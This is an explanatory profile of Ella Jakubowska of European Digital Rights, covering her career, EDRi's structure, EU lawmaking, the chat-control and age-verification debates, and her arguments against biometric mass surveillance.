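# Ella Jakubowska: career, work at European Digital Rights and role in Reclaim Your Face

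## From an engineering company to digital rights

Ella Jakubowska is head of policy at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of civil society organisations that defends rights and freedoms online. She became known as a leading public voice of Reclaim Your Face, a coalition campaign that began in November 2020 and sought a ban on biometric mass surveillance in the EU. Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as the face, fingerprints or gait, that can identify a person. The campaigners use "biometric mass surveillance" to mean the untargeted or arbitrarily targeted use of such data on people in public places. The most familiar form is facial recognition, software that compares or analyses images of faces. Jakubowska has also worked on the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others. EDRi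 (2024) noted when announcing her appointment as head of policy that Politico had listed her among the 28 most influential people in EU tech policy in 2021.

Jakubowska studied English literature, worked for an engineering company, took a master's degree in human rights and then joined EDRi as an intern. This is an unusual background for a Brussels policy specialist.

### Literature, engineering and human rights

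Almost everything public about her life before EDRi comes from biographies of a few lines each, published online by EDRi and the hosts of her talks and articles. The biographies are consistent with one another, but this is weak confirmation because speakers usually supply their own. None of them names the company or the universities, or gives dates for her degrees and jobs, and her published interviews do not provide these details either.

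The only source for Jakubowska's first degree is the Heinrich Böll Foundation's page *Ella Jakubowska*, where the German political foundation lists "a degree in English Literature" alongside her master's. The degree fits with her remark in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi* that she avoided books and podcasts about her work and kept to her "first love: contemporary fiction".

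EDRi says that she held several roles at an international engineering and technology company, and its staff page, *Our Team*, adds that she "led digital transformation initiatives" there. Earlier biographies describe a more modest role. about:intel, an online publication on surveillance and intelligence, wrote only that she had "worked in digital transformation" for such a company. The two versions do not conflict, since she may well have moved up, but no source describes a particular project, how many people she led or how long she stayed.

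Digital transformation is business language for reorganising a company's work around software and data. In an engineering firm it might mean replacing paper inspection records with a shared database, or using readings from machines to decide when to service them. If Jakubowska came to digital rights from the "tech sector", it was in this sense. Her biographies do not place her at a social media platform, a search company or a maker of surveillance software. She most likely worked on an engineering firm's own digital projects, though the biographies are too short to rule out work for the firm's customers.

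In the 2024 announcement, EDRi traced her change of direction to this job, which awakened her interest in digitalisation and data science and showed her that she wanted to approach both "from a societal perspective". Someone introducing a data system inside a company has to ask whether it works, what it costs and whether staff will use it. From a societal perspective, the same system raises questions about the people the data describe, who may never have agreed to it and may not know it exists.

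She then took an MSc in human rights, which her biographies describe slightly differently. The digital rights organisation Access Now, on the page *Ella Jakubowska* published alongside an October 2020 article, describes an interdisciplinary degree with research on feminist approaches to science and technology. c-base, a Berlin hacker space that hosted her for a talk in December 2021, refers to the "sociology" of science and technology. A later biography in the online magazine Tech Policy Press leaves out feminism and lists international law alongside the sociology of technology. Human rights degrees normally include law, so the biographies probably pick out different parts of the same course.

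Sociologists of science and technology study how people's interests and assumptions shape the design of machines, measurements and statistics, and how the results change relations between people. Feminist scholars in the field look particularly at gender. They ask who does the designing, whose body or habits are treated as the norm, and who suffers when a design fits badly. EDRi also describes her focus as "intersectional", which means studying gender together with race, disability, class and other divisions. For instance, a system may fail Black women in ways that an average for all women, or for all Black people, would hide.

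For example, an engineer testing software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of the face would ask how often its output matches the labels in a set of test images. A feminist sociologist would ask who decided that the labels should be "male" and "female", why appearance should determine gender, and what happens at a gate or a border to someone the software misclassifies. These questions would remain even if the software were more accurate. Jakubowska used the same example in her 2019 article for EDRi, *Facial recognition and fundamental rights 101*, warning that such classification can infringe the dignity of gender non-conforming people and build stereotypes into decisions about them.

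### A chance trip to Tunis

While she was studying for the master's, according to EDRi, "a chance trip to RightsCon Tunis" convinced her that digital rights was where she wanted to be.

RightsCon is a summit on human rights and technology that Access Now has run since 2011. EDRi gives no date for the trip, but Access Now's *Outcomes Report* (2019) dates the Tunis meeting to 11 to 14 June 2019. It drew 2,797 participants from 122 countries to more than 450 sessions, and it was the first RightsCon in Africa or the Middle East. Just over half of the participants came from civil society, 14 per cent from companies and 9 per cent from governments and intergovernmental bodies. The Internet Society's *RightsCon 2019* also notes that many young people attended. For a student with a corporate background, it was a chance to see people from all these groups argue over the same systems, some of them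 for a living.

Facial recognition was on the programme. Microsoft ran a session on whether faces deserve the same protection as phones, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, ran one on how to stop biometric surveillance that had already expanded beyond facial recognition. There is no evidence that she attended either session, so neither can be identified as the start of her later campaign. EDRi has not explained what made the trip a matter of chance.

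EDRi published her facial recognition article on 4 December 2019, less than six months after the summit closed, and the byline describes her as an "EDRi intern" at the time of writing. The exact start date of the internship is not public. In the interview with the European AI & Society Fund, she said she had joined EDRi three and a half years earlier. The interview is undated, but it discusses the French bill on the 2024 Olympics, which places it in about spring 2023 and would put her arrival in autumn 2019.

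EDRi was also looking for a head of policy that summer. The vacancy, *Head of Policy* (2019), had a deadline of 16 June, two days after RightsCon ended, and called for at least six years of relevant experience in a similar role. Jakubowska had none, as far as the record shows, but she was head of policy herself less than five years later.

### The organisation she joined

EDRi dates from June 2002 and opened its Brussels office in 2009. According to its *Job vacancy* (2014), the office had grown from one employee to five in three years. By the time of the 2019 vacancy, EDRi had 42 member organisations. It now counts more than fifty organisations in its network and lists twenty staff in Brussels, seven of them in the policy team that Jakubowska leads.

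The network and the office are different things, and both matter to her work. In *Our Network*, EDRi describes three ways of belonging:

- Members are non-profit organisations that defend rights in digital technology, independently of commercial, industrial and political interests. They vote in the General Assembly and have an equal voice in EDRi's political positions. Among them are Privacy International, the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club and Access Now itself.
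- Affiliates are organisations on the way to membership, normally within two years. They join strategic discussions.
- Observers may be individuals, such as researchers, or organisations that do not meet the membership rules or whose mission or methods differ from EDRi's. Amnesty International is one. They take part in discussions of EDRi's positions.

The General Assembly elects a board, whose members serve at most two three-year terms. EDRi's *Board* states that they act as individuals, not for the organisations that employ them. An executive director runs the Brussels staff. When Jakubowska speaks for EDRi, she presents positions that dozens of independent groups, some large and some very small, have helped shape.

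The arrangement also gives local findings a wider audience. The MacArthur Foundation, an American funder, describes the case of Slaviša Milanov, a Serbian journalist who suspected in February 2024 that someone had hacked his phone while the police had it. Amnesty's security laboratory found traces of spyware on the phone and determined that someone had extracted data from it. Amnesty included the case in a report on the Serbian authorities' use of digital tools against civil society, and EDRi helped the report reach a much wider public.

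Most of the policy team's effort goes into legislation. In 2026, EDRi advertised for a senior policy adviser to follow new EU proposals, work out what they would mean for human rights, and draft position papers, letters and amendments (replacement wording that a politician can put forward). The adviser would also tell EDRi's members what is happening in Brussels, coordinate their working groups, and speak for the network at hearings and to the press. EDRi ruled out remote work because so much of the job happens in face-to-face meetings.

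The same advertisement shows why Jakubowska's degree in the sociology of technology was not a disadvantage. It listed social science, law and computer science alike as useful backgrounds. EDRi also wrote that it sees AI as a political project and "a nexus of power, not a neutral tool", which is close to the starting point of her field. Jakubowska had to learn from outside how the EU institutions work, though some of her colleagues had worked in them. Simeon de Brouwer, for example, helped to draft a regulation at the European Commission and then worked on it in the European Parliament before he joined EDRi.

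### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have to agree on an identical text. Parliament represents the EU's citizens and the Council represents the governments of its member states, according to a briefing by Del Monte (2025) for Parliament's research service. This process is called the ordinary legislative procedure, and it covers the great majority of EU policy, including the AI Act.

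Outsiders can try to influence the Commission before it has written anything. They can also use a European Citizens' Initiative, as Reclaim Your Face did. This is an official petition that the Commission must respond to if it gathers one million valid signatures and meets minimum numbers in seven countries. A successful petition does not guarantee a law. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the Commission decides whether to act and must explain its decision.

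Parliament refers a proposal to the committee responsible for the subject. One political group supplies the rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's report and leads the later negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *Overview*, each of the other groups may appoint a shadow rapporteur to coordinate its amendments. These few members and their assistants are the obvious people for an EDRi adviser to approach, because only a member can put forward an amendment. The whole Parliament then votes on its position, which at this stage needs a simple majority.

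The governments work in parallel. A working party of national experts handles the technical questions, and a committee of the member states' ambassadors handles the more political ones. The Council often agrees on a "general approach", an early statement of its position, before Parliament has voted. The governments are harder for a Brussels office to reach because their positions come from national capitals. EDRi's structure helps here, since a member organisation in Warsaw or Lisbon can approach its own government.

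The formal procedure allows up to three readings, or rounds of examination and amendment. The first has no time limit. In the second, Parliament and the Council each have three months, or four with an extension. Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members, currently 361 of 720, to amend or reject the Council's position. If the two still disagree, a conciliation committee tries to write a joint text for both to approve.

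Laws now very rarely get that far. Every file in Parliament's 2019–2024 term, when the AI Act passed, ended in agreement at first reading or early in the second, according to the European Parliament. Representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate these agreements in informal meetings called trilogues. Each institution must still formally approve the result. Trilogues can save years, but campaigners cannot take part in them, and a ban that Parliament has voted for can emerge with exceptions that the governments wanted. Advisers therefore do much of their work in the months before trilogues begin, while members of Parliament are drafting amendments and the governments have not yet settled their positions.

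## Roles at EDRi, from intern to head of policy

In December 2019 Jakubowska was an intern at EDRi, writing about facial recognition. By October 2020 she led its advocacy on biometrics, and in February 2024 EDRi put her in charge of its policy team.

No single source lists her jobs in order. The table gives the earliest dated page for each title, so she may have started some jobs months earlier. After the 2019 byline, the evidence comes from EDRi's staff page as it stood in October 2020 and September 2021, a consultation response naming her as the contact (EDRi, 2024), and EDRi's announcement of her promotion.

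| Earliest dated page | Title | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2019 | Intern | Writing about facial recognition |
| 31 October 2020 | Policy and campaigns officer | Leading advocacy on biometrics; helping with AI and non-discrimination |
| 19 September 2021 | Policy adviser | Leading advocacy on biometric mass surveillance by police, other authorities and companies |
| 30 January 2024 | Senior policy adviser | Leading advocacy on facial recognition, confidential communications and age verification |
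| 27 February 2024 | Head of policy | Leading the policy team and representing EDRi |

Jakubowska took on responsibility early, partly because the team was small. In October 2020 it had five people, including its head, and each covered a large subject.

Sources are scarcest for the period between September 2021 and January 2024, when her work changed most. According to an author profile in the online magazine Social Europe, probably from 2023, she led EDRi's work on two more laws, the CSA Regulation and Prüm II. Colleagues had covered both subjects in 2021. Diego Naranjo, then head of policy, followed the law on child sexual abuse material, and Chloé Berthélémy handled the exchange of police information.

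Prüm II, which the EU adopted in 2024, governs automated searches between national police databases. The older Prüm rules covered DNA profiles, fingerprints and vehicle registrations. Prüm II added facial images, and countries that choose to take part can also search an index of one another's police records. An investigator in one country can submit a suspect's photograph and receive possible matches from another. Such a search is a form of facial recognition, so Prüm II was close to Jakubowska's existing work, whereas the CSA Regulation was much further from it.

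### Scanning private messages

In 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order online services to search their users' messages for child sexual abuse. The orders could have applied even to end-to-end encrypted services, according to *CSAM Regulation*, an article in the European criminal law journal eucrim.

The proposal covered known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. To find a known image, a service computes a short code from each picture and compares it with the codes of images already confirmed as abuse. New images have no confirmed match, so software has to estimate what they show. To detect grooming, it has to interpret conversations. Mistakes are more likely in the last two tasks. On a service carrying a billion messages a day, software that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

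Encryption creates a separate difficulty because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read an end-to-end encrypted message. A company that had to search such messages would need to weaken the encryption or inspect the content on the user's phone, which is called client-side scanning. In 2021, a group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language briefing by the anoni.net community.

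In articles filed under Jakubowska's name, EDRi warned that the proposal would "obliterate privacy, security and free expression for everyone online". It said people would no longer be able to trust communications such as work emails and messages to a doctor. EDRi also appealed to the presumption of innocence, since a search of everybody's messages begins without reason to suspect the people who wrote them.

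Child protection groups see the technology differently. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove abuse images, wrote in November 2025 that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. A coalition of children's organisations wants a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection that includes grooming. There is a strong case for going beyond known images, because a list of known images can contain only abuse that somebody has already found. Governments that favour broad scanning add that much material is easy to find. Spain's representative told other member states that Spanish civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission argues that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale across the EU.

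Some supporters also say they want privacy protected. Murphy (2026) reported in *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* that the Irish Children's Rights Alliance had called for lasting protections balanced with privacy rights.

Jakubowska shares the aim of protecting children. In *Chat Control is in the final stretch*, a signed EDRi article from February 2026, she argues that fundamental rights and technical limits still apply even when the goal is that important. She also argues that the best way to deal with illegal content is to remove it at its source.

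In Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026), German media law scholar Stephan Dreyer accepts that mass scanning can identify many abuse images and seems effective for removing them, but he objects that it subjects all citizens' private communications to scrutiny. He suggests targeted orders where there is concrete suspicion, along with better-equipped investigators. The technical arguments against scanning are weakest for known images on unencrypted services, where errors are rarer and encryption is not an obstacle, so the remaining question there is the one of principle that Dreyer raises.

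Parliament moved towards EDRi's position in November 2023. Its civil liberties committee approved a text on 14 November, and Parliament adopted it as its own position on 22 November with support from all seven political groups. The text kept mandatory detection but limited it to cases of reasonable suspicion, and only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval. It also protected end-to-end encryption.

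The Council took two more years to agree on a position. Seven governments in a row, each chairing the Council for six months, failed to find one. Denmark first tried to revive mandatory scanning, then proposed on 13 November 2025 to drop it and protect encryption. The version the governments agreed on later that month would instead permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) credited digital rights groups, including EDRi, with the change. But EFF is EDRi's ally on this issue, and eucrim gives more weight to opposition from several governments and doubts about compatibility with EU data protection law. Jakubowska left the cause open, calling the agreement unexpected and asking whether the citizens' campaign FightChatControl.eu had played a role.

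### Age verification

Jakubowska was also EDRi's contact on age verification, which raises a similar conflict between child protection and privacy. The 2024 consultation response concerned a draft Online Safety Code from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. The draft required "robust age verification" on video platforms that mainly offer pornography or gratuitous violence. It did not accept a user's own statement of age, because a child can lie about a date of birth. The Commission argued in its CSA proposal that a private messaging service at risk of being used for grooming must know which of its users are children before it can protect them.

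In October 2023, EDRi published a position paper, *Online age verification and children's rights*, with the support of nineteen other organisations. EDRi objected to making age checks mandatory across the board, though not to every check, and wanted regulators to decide case by case whether one was necessary and proportionate.

The objections concern how the checks work. An identity document reveals a person's name, date of birth and nationality, although the service only needs to know whether they are over 18. A leak of such records from a pornography site could also reveal sexual preferences. Software that estimates age from a face processes biometric data and makes more mistakes with racialised people and people with certain disabilities. It can also lock out adults who look young. Strict checks may keep older teenagers from useful material about health or sexuality.

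EDRi also described a system it could accept. The service would receive only a yes or no about an age threshold, and nobody could connect the user's identity with their browsing. The system would use no biometric data and offer an alternative to people without identity papers. EDRi surveyed the available methods in autumn 2023 and found that none met these conditions. Until one did, EDRi preferred self-declared age combined with safe default settings. The regulator's objection still applies because a child can lie, so EDRi's proposal depends on how much harm the default settings prevent.

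### Leading the policy team

As head of policy, Jakubowska represents EDRi and connects the work of advisers who cover their own policy areas. EDRi divides this work into state surveillance, platform power and "tech & society", and her role includes making the links between them more visible. Simeon de Brouwer now covers the CSA Regulation and age verification, while Berthélémy leads on policing and migration and Jan Penfrat on platforms. In June 2026, EDRi advertised for a senior AI adviser who would report to her. According to Tech Policy Press, she also leads EDRi's strategic advocacy and frequently gives evidence to EU institutions.

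The subjects overlap. The EU's ePrivacy rules, for example, limit both commercial tracking and state access to communications, so a change meant to help advertisers can also affect surveillance. In 2026 EDRi was defending those rules while opposing parts of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify digital law. It was also publicising spyware attacks on at least 14 people in Serbia and challenging a planned agreement that would let US border authorities screen travellers against biometric databases. Someone has to decide which of these issues a small office should focus on and keep its advisers from contradicting one another.

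In its 2024 announcement, EDRi said she would also support the process of "decolonising the digital rights field". Here, decolonising means examining how inequalities rooted in colonialism, especially racism, affect who works in digital rights, who receives funding and whose problems count as important, and giving more power to the people who are left out. An organisation might ask, for instance, why it knows so much more about online advertising than about the databases that police use on migrants. The process began before her promotion, and by 2021 her colleague Sarah Chander was working on it with the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights.

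Jakubowska still speaks on individual policy issues. On 1 February 2026 she gave two talks at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference in Brussels, one on the threat age verification poses to open source and the other on how civil society can engage with policymakers. EDRi's staff page listed her as head of policy in July 2026, the latest public confirmation that she holds the post.

### Her February 2026 article

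The article on the CSA Regulation appeared on 25 February 2026, when Parliament and the Council were in trilogues. Jakubowska welcomed the Council's retreat from forced scanning but warned readers not to relax. She criticised the Council for not requiring national authorities to be independent, and for a provision on removing search results that could distract from taking down the material itself. She expected the Commission to use its role in the talks to defend its original plan.

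Her main concern was mandatory age verification, which the Commission and the Council both wanted for services classed as risky under the law. She argued that the method of assessing risk would automatically put any secure, privacy-respecting service in that class. People might then have to show identity papers or scan their faces before using Signal, sending an email or downloading an app. Anyone without the right document could lose access to private communication online. Whistleblowers and patients writing to a therapist might hesitate to write at all.

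This forecast assumes that the final law would keep the broad risk test and that services would use checks that reveal identity. The system EDRi had described as acceptable in 2024 would check people's ages without linking their chats to their names. Her claim is strongest if no such system is available, and the survey behind EDRi's view was by then more than two years old. But even a private check could exclude people who lack the documents to pass it.

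She preferred Parliament's version, which left age checks optional and set privacy and security conditions for any service that used them. She also pointed out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already allows age verification where it is necessary and proportionate.

By August the negotiators had agreed to remove the age verification provisions and protect encryption, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), which de Brouwer wrote with Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft. There is no evidence of how much her article or EDRi's lobbying contributed.

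### The negotiations up to December 2026

For most of the time since 2021, temporary rules have allowed voluntary scanning by exempting companies from the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The EU extended the rules in 2024, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending them again, by two years. In her February article, Jakubowska objected that nobody had shown the rules to be necessary or proportionate.

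Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March 2026, and the rules lapsed in early April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue "voluntary action", but EFF noted it was unclear whether this meant scanning, which would now risk breaching EU law. The governments then sent the proposal back to Parliament for a second reading. Telecompaper's *EU council seeks to reinstate interim measures against online child sexual abuse* reported that the Council's stated aim was to protect minors while the permanent law was under negotiation.

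On 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting the text, but more than a hundred did not vote and the rejection fell short of the absolute majority required at second reading. Amendments to limit scanning to suspects and to exclude new images and grooming also got more votes for than against but fell short of that majority. Members did pass amendments to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. The new rules took effect on 31 July 2026 and run until 3 April 2028.

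EDRi took the votes as proof that Parliament would not accept mass scanning in the permanent law, which needs only a simple majority at first reading. The votes are good evidence of where Parliament stood in July, but a compromise text and higher attendance could lead to a different result.

The trilogues on the permanent law had begun on 9 December 2025, and the negotiators provisionally settled parts of the text in the first half of 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). The sixth round, on 29 September, produced no agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). According to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

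Even the agreement on encryption then came into doubt. The German Bar Association warned that Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scanning rules, and that this could open the way to client-side scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) traced the latest negotiating positions to a document leaked on 1 December. Meanwhile, the campaigner and former member of Parliament Patrick Breyer reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

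The Internet Watch Foundation, by contrast, told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk unless a deal was reached "without delay" (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their negotiating mandate, and the next trilogue was due on 8 December. If those talks fail, companies can continue scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary rules until April 2028.

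## Her case against facial recognition in public places

Jakubowska had set out most of her argument against facial recognition by the middle of 2020. Her December 2019 article began a five-part series of explainers. EDRi's page *Facial Recognition & Biometric Mass Surveillance* lists the last part under 12 February 2020. The later articles covered governments' reactions, common uses such as Facebook tagging and border gates, the trade in personal data, and a cautionary tale of harm.

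EDRi published the policy paper *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* on 13 May 2020, with Jakubowska as lead author and Diego Naranjo as co-lead. Twenty-eight organisations took part in the consultation on it, so it represents the network's position as well as hers. She later explained the same ideas more informally in SHARE Foundation's *SHARE Interview*. The foundation, a Serbian member of EDRi, was campaigning against new cameras in Belgrade.

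### Verifying, identifying and classifying

In her first EDRi article, Jakubowska divided facial recognition into three tasks of increasing complexity:

- Verifying a face means checking it against one picture, as a passport gate does.
- Identifying a face means looking for it in a database, for instance to find out whether someone on the street is a known criminal.
- Classifying a face means estimating something about the person, such as age, gender or race.

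She wrote that the risks of facial recognition depend on how it is used. At a passport gate, the traveller knows about the check, and the software makes a single comparison, usually between two clear pictures. Identification doesn't require the person's cooperation and involves far more comparisons. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, it would hardly ever accept the wrong person at the gate, but a search of a million photographs would wrongly match about ten strangers.

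Jakubowska considered classification the most controversial task. Some companies sell software that they say can read emotions or detect lies from a face, which she compared to physiognomy, the discredited belief that a face reveals character. In the 2020 paper, Jakubowska and Naranjo cited a review by leading researchers that found no scientific support for detecting emotions by video analysis. They also criticised iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that included a lie detector for people entering the EU. The project ended in August 2019, and no real travellers took part in its Greek trials.

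The paper puts less weight on these distinctions. It groups recognition, identification and detection together as "processing", because EU data protection authorities hold that a system can identify people without learning their names, by telling them apart. The paper is concerned with untargeted processing in public places, including streets, shopping centres, stadiums and online spaces. Its argument does not cover people unlocking their own phones.

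### Why accuracy is not her main objection

In the first article, Jakubowska wrote that a system meant to spot terrorists at an airport "could be considered 99% accurate" without finding a single one. To use invented figures, if 10 of 10,000 travellers are wanted, a system that flags nobody is right about the other 9,990 and so is 99.9 per cent accurate. A system that flags all 10, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 100 innocent people, is 99 per cent accurate. It would therefore rank lower on accuracy, even though it finds every wanted traveller and the other system finds none.

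Police could solve this problem by reporting how many wanted people a system misses and how many innocent people it flags. Jakubowska's argument about discrimination is harder to answer. She and Naranjo cited the researcher Joy Buolamwini's work on facial analysis software, which makes far more mistakes with women of colour. False matches can therefore bring repeated police attention to people who already get too much of it. But Jakubowska argued that if engineers removed this difference, police could use the improved system to target minorities more effectively, including people whom nobody suspected of a crime. The paper concludes that biometric mass surveillance with perfect accuracy "can be even worse". How likely this is depends on the police force and the laws that restrain it.

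*Policing FRT*, published by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, makes the same argument and warns that the technology could turn people into "walking licence plates".

One difficulty for campaigners making this argument is that many of the best-known cases of harm are mistakes. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* lists fourteen documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. The last is that of Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Williams's case is strong evidence against careless police use of fallible software, but much weaker evidence against a system that works.

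A case in a later article fits Jakubowska's argument better. *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight* (Jakubowska, Maryam and Mahmoudi, 2023) describes how New York police used facial recognition software to correctly identify Dwreck Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser, after he took part in a protest. Officers then harassed him at his apartment for four hours without a warrant.

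### What changes when cameras can recognise people

Jakubowska's central objection is that facial recognition takes away people's anonymity in public. People who pass on the street can see each other's faces but usually cannot identify each other, whereas a camera linked to a database can identify them. She wrote in 2019 that people can reset a stolen password but not their face, which they can hardly avoid showing in public. She told SHARE Foundation that authorities could also link sightings of a face to criminal, health and browsing records, and so build an intimate picture of someone's life.

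She expects people who know this to behave differently. They might stay away from a protest or stop meeting certain friends, although they have done nothing wrong. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The paper quotes a 1983 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may decide not to go, and that this harms democracy. The court's reasoning is plausible, but it does not measure the effect. Jakubowska told SHARE that the changes in behaviour had been "well substantiated", but did not say how large they would be on an ordinary street.

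Function creep, the reuse of a system for new purposes, makes both problems worse. In the interview she said it happens partly because, once a government has paid for cameras and software, it seems wasteful not to do more with them, though nobody designed the safeguards for the new use. For example, a city can add face searches to ordinary CCTV cameras it installed years ago. In France, La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group in the EDRi network, has collected reports of police officers photographing people's faces with a phone during street checks and seeing an identity appear on the screen.

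She accepts that unlocking a phone with a face is less dangerous because the data stay on the device, but she worries that it gets people used to treating their faces as passwords and encourages them to accept riskier uses.

Private companies design many of these systems and may understand them better than the governments that buy them. Jakubowska fears this gives firms influence over public spaces without accountability to the public. Some keep their methods secret as intellectual property, so neither the people affected nor the state can examine how the software reaches a result. The fourth part of the series, EDRi's *Stalked by your digital doppelganger?* (2020), considered what would happen if companies that already make their money from personal data could combine it with facial recognition.

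Her main example is Clearview AI, an American company that collected images of faces from the internet and offered police a service to search them. Italian and Greek regulators fined it millions of euros, and the Swedish regulator fined the national police for using it. These fines support her concern about companies, but they also show that data protection law already covered some of the practices she opposed.

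Jakubowska argues that the burden would fall unequally because police would use the technology most on groups they already watch closely, such as people of colour, Roma, Muslims, migrants and political activists. The 2023 article cites Amnesty International's finding that people in areas with more racist stop-and-search policing are likely to be more exposed to facial recognition. Her two co-authors worked for Amnesty, so this is not independent support, but others can check the claim about where surveillance happens.

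### The demands of the 2020 paper

When the paper appeared, the European Commission was consulting the public on a plan to treat facial recognition as "high risk" and require checks before its use. According to ID Tech Wire, a news site on identity technology, the Commission had considered a temporary ban earlier that year and dropped the idea. Jakubowska told the press that biometric mass surveillance would make the suspicion of the pandemic months "a permanent feature of public life".

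Jakubowska and Naranjo rejected the Commission's approach altogether. They argued that untargeted surveillance damages the "essence" of rights such as privacy, a core that EU law does not let governments sacrifice for any benefit. They thought assessing the risks of such surveillance made as little sense as assessing the risks of torture.

This legal argument is weaker than it sounds. The EU's Court of Justice had held that general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of privacy. But in an earlier case about stored records of who had contacted whom, the court found that essence unaffected because the law did not cover the content of messages. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote. A record of faces on a street could be closer to either case.

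The authors also held that biometric mass surveillance was already illegal. They wanted an explicit ban because at least fifteen European countries had experimented with it anyway, and data protection authorities lacked the money and political backing to stop them. The paper made six demands:

- Governments should immediately halt all biometric processing in public spaces that could amount to mass surveillance.
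- Governments should disclose every existing and planned system of this kind.
- Governments should drop planned laws that would establish such systems, and allow only targeted, proportionate identity checks with remedies for abuse.
- The Commission should stop funding projects that could contribute to biometric mass surveillance, and EU bodies should ensure that governments cannot use the technology to abuse rights.
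- The Commission should review EU laws on biometrics and, where appropriate, rewrite or repeal them.
- The Commission should bring in an immediate and indefinite ban, through legislation and, if necessary, court action against governments.

The ban would still have let police use biometrics against a particular suspect if a clear law allowed it, they had reasonable suspicion of a serious crime, and a judge or other independent authority approved. They would also have had to tell people whose data they had captured and give them a way to complain.

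Under the paper's proposed ban, consent did not automatically make a system acceptable. The ban covered a trial of face scans at the entrance to a Marseille high school, although the organisers said that students and parents had agreed. France's data protection authority had pointed out that identity badges would do the same job, and the paper argued that pupils could not freely refuse a public authority.

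### The "Mr H" case

Police can also run facial recognition on recorded images, long after the event. In an April 2023 article, Jakubowska and colleagues used a French burglary to show why this worried them. After thieves robbed a logistics company in 2019, police compared security footage with a government database of 8 million facial images. The system returned about 200 possible suspects. Police singled out one, whom the article calls Mr H, and charged him despite a lack of physical evidence. His lawyer asked for information on how the system had compiled the list, but the court refused and sentenced Mr H to 18 months in prison.

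The French law professor Juliette Lelieur describes what is almost certainly the same case in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in France* (2024), although she does not name the defendant. She dates the Lyon criminal court's ruling to 31 October 2019 and also gives 8 million as the number of face images in the police file. She considers it legal to compare suspects' pictures with this file. La Quadrature du Net objects that the only basis for this practice is a brief mention in a 2012 decree, with no rules on who may search the file, in what situation or under what supervision.

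Only a few people can have committed the burglary, so nearly everyone on the list of 200 was innocent of it. Such a list may be a reasonable place to start an investigation, but it is weak evidence against any one person, and a defendant cannot properly challenge it without knowing how the software produced it. It is unclear how much the verdict depended on the list. The source is a short opinion piece by campaigners, and its phrase "a lack of physical evidence" does not rule out other kinds of evidence.

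The case is also a poor example of mass surveillance, because police were investigating a particular crime and searched a file of people they had already recorded as suspects. Rules on disclosure and corroborating evidence could have addressed the unfairness at the trial. The article's broader warning is that police could use the same method to search months of old footage from any ordinary camera and find out who attended a protest, visited an abortion clinic or met a journalist.

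The Commission had argued that the extra time for searching recordings helps limit the harm. Jakubowska and her co-authors replied that delay does not restore anonymity. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, quotes a similar view from Francesco Ragazzi of Leiden University, who thinks later identification is potentially more harmful because police can combine data from more sources. Officers can use the extra time to check an alibi before they arrest anyone, but in Kimberlee Williams's case nobody used it to check whether she could have been in Maryland.

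These searches have also increased while drawing less public attention than live cameras. British police made 3,360 searches of recorded images through their national database in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing*, an article by Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of a British civil liberties group.

### Arguments for and against a ban

The best evidence for allowing live facial recognition comes from London, though it responds to the general case for a ban rather than to Jakubowska herself. The technology led to 1,135 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK government defending police use of facial recognition*. The force also says facial recognition contributed to the city's record-low murder rate. Its lawyer, Anya Proops, told the High Court that the cameras find wanted people whom officers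 would otherwise miss in the crowd. She called the intrusion minimal because the system automatically deletes the data of anyone not on a watchlist.

The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but they do not show how many of those people officers would have found without the cameras. Murder rates also have many causes.

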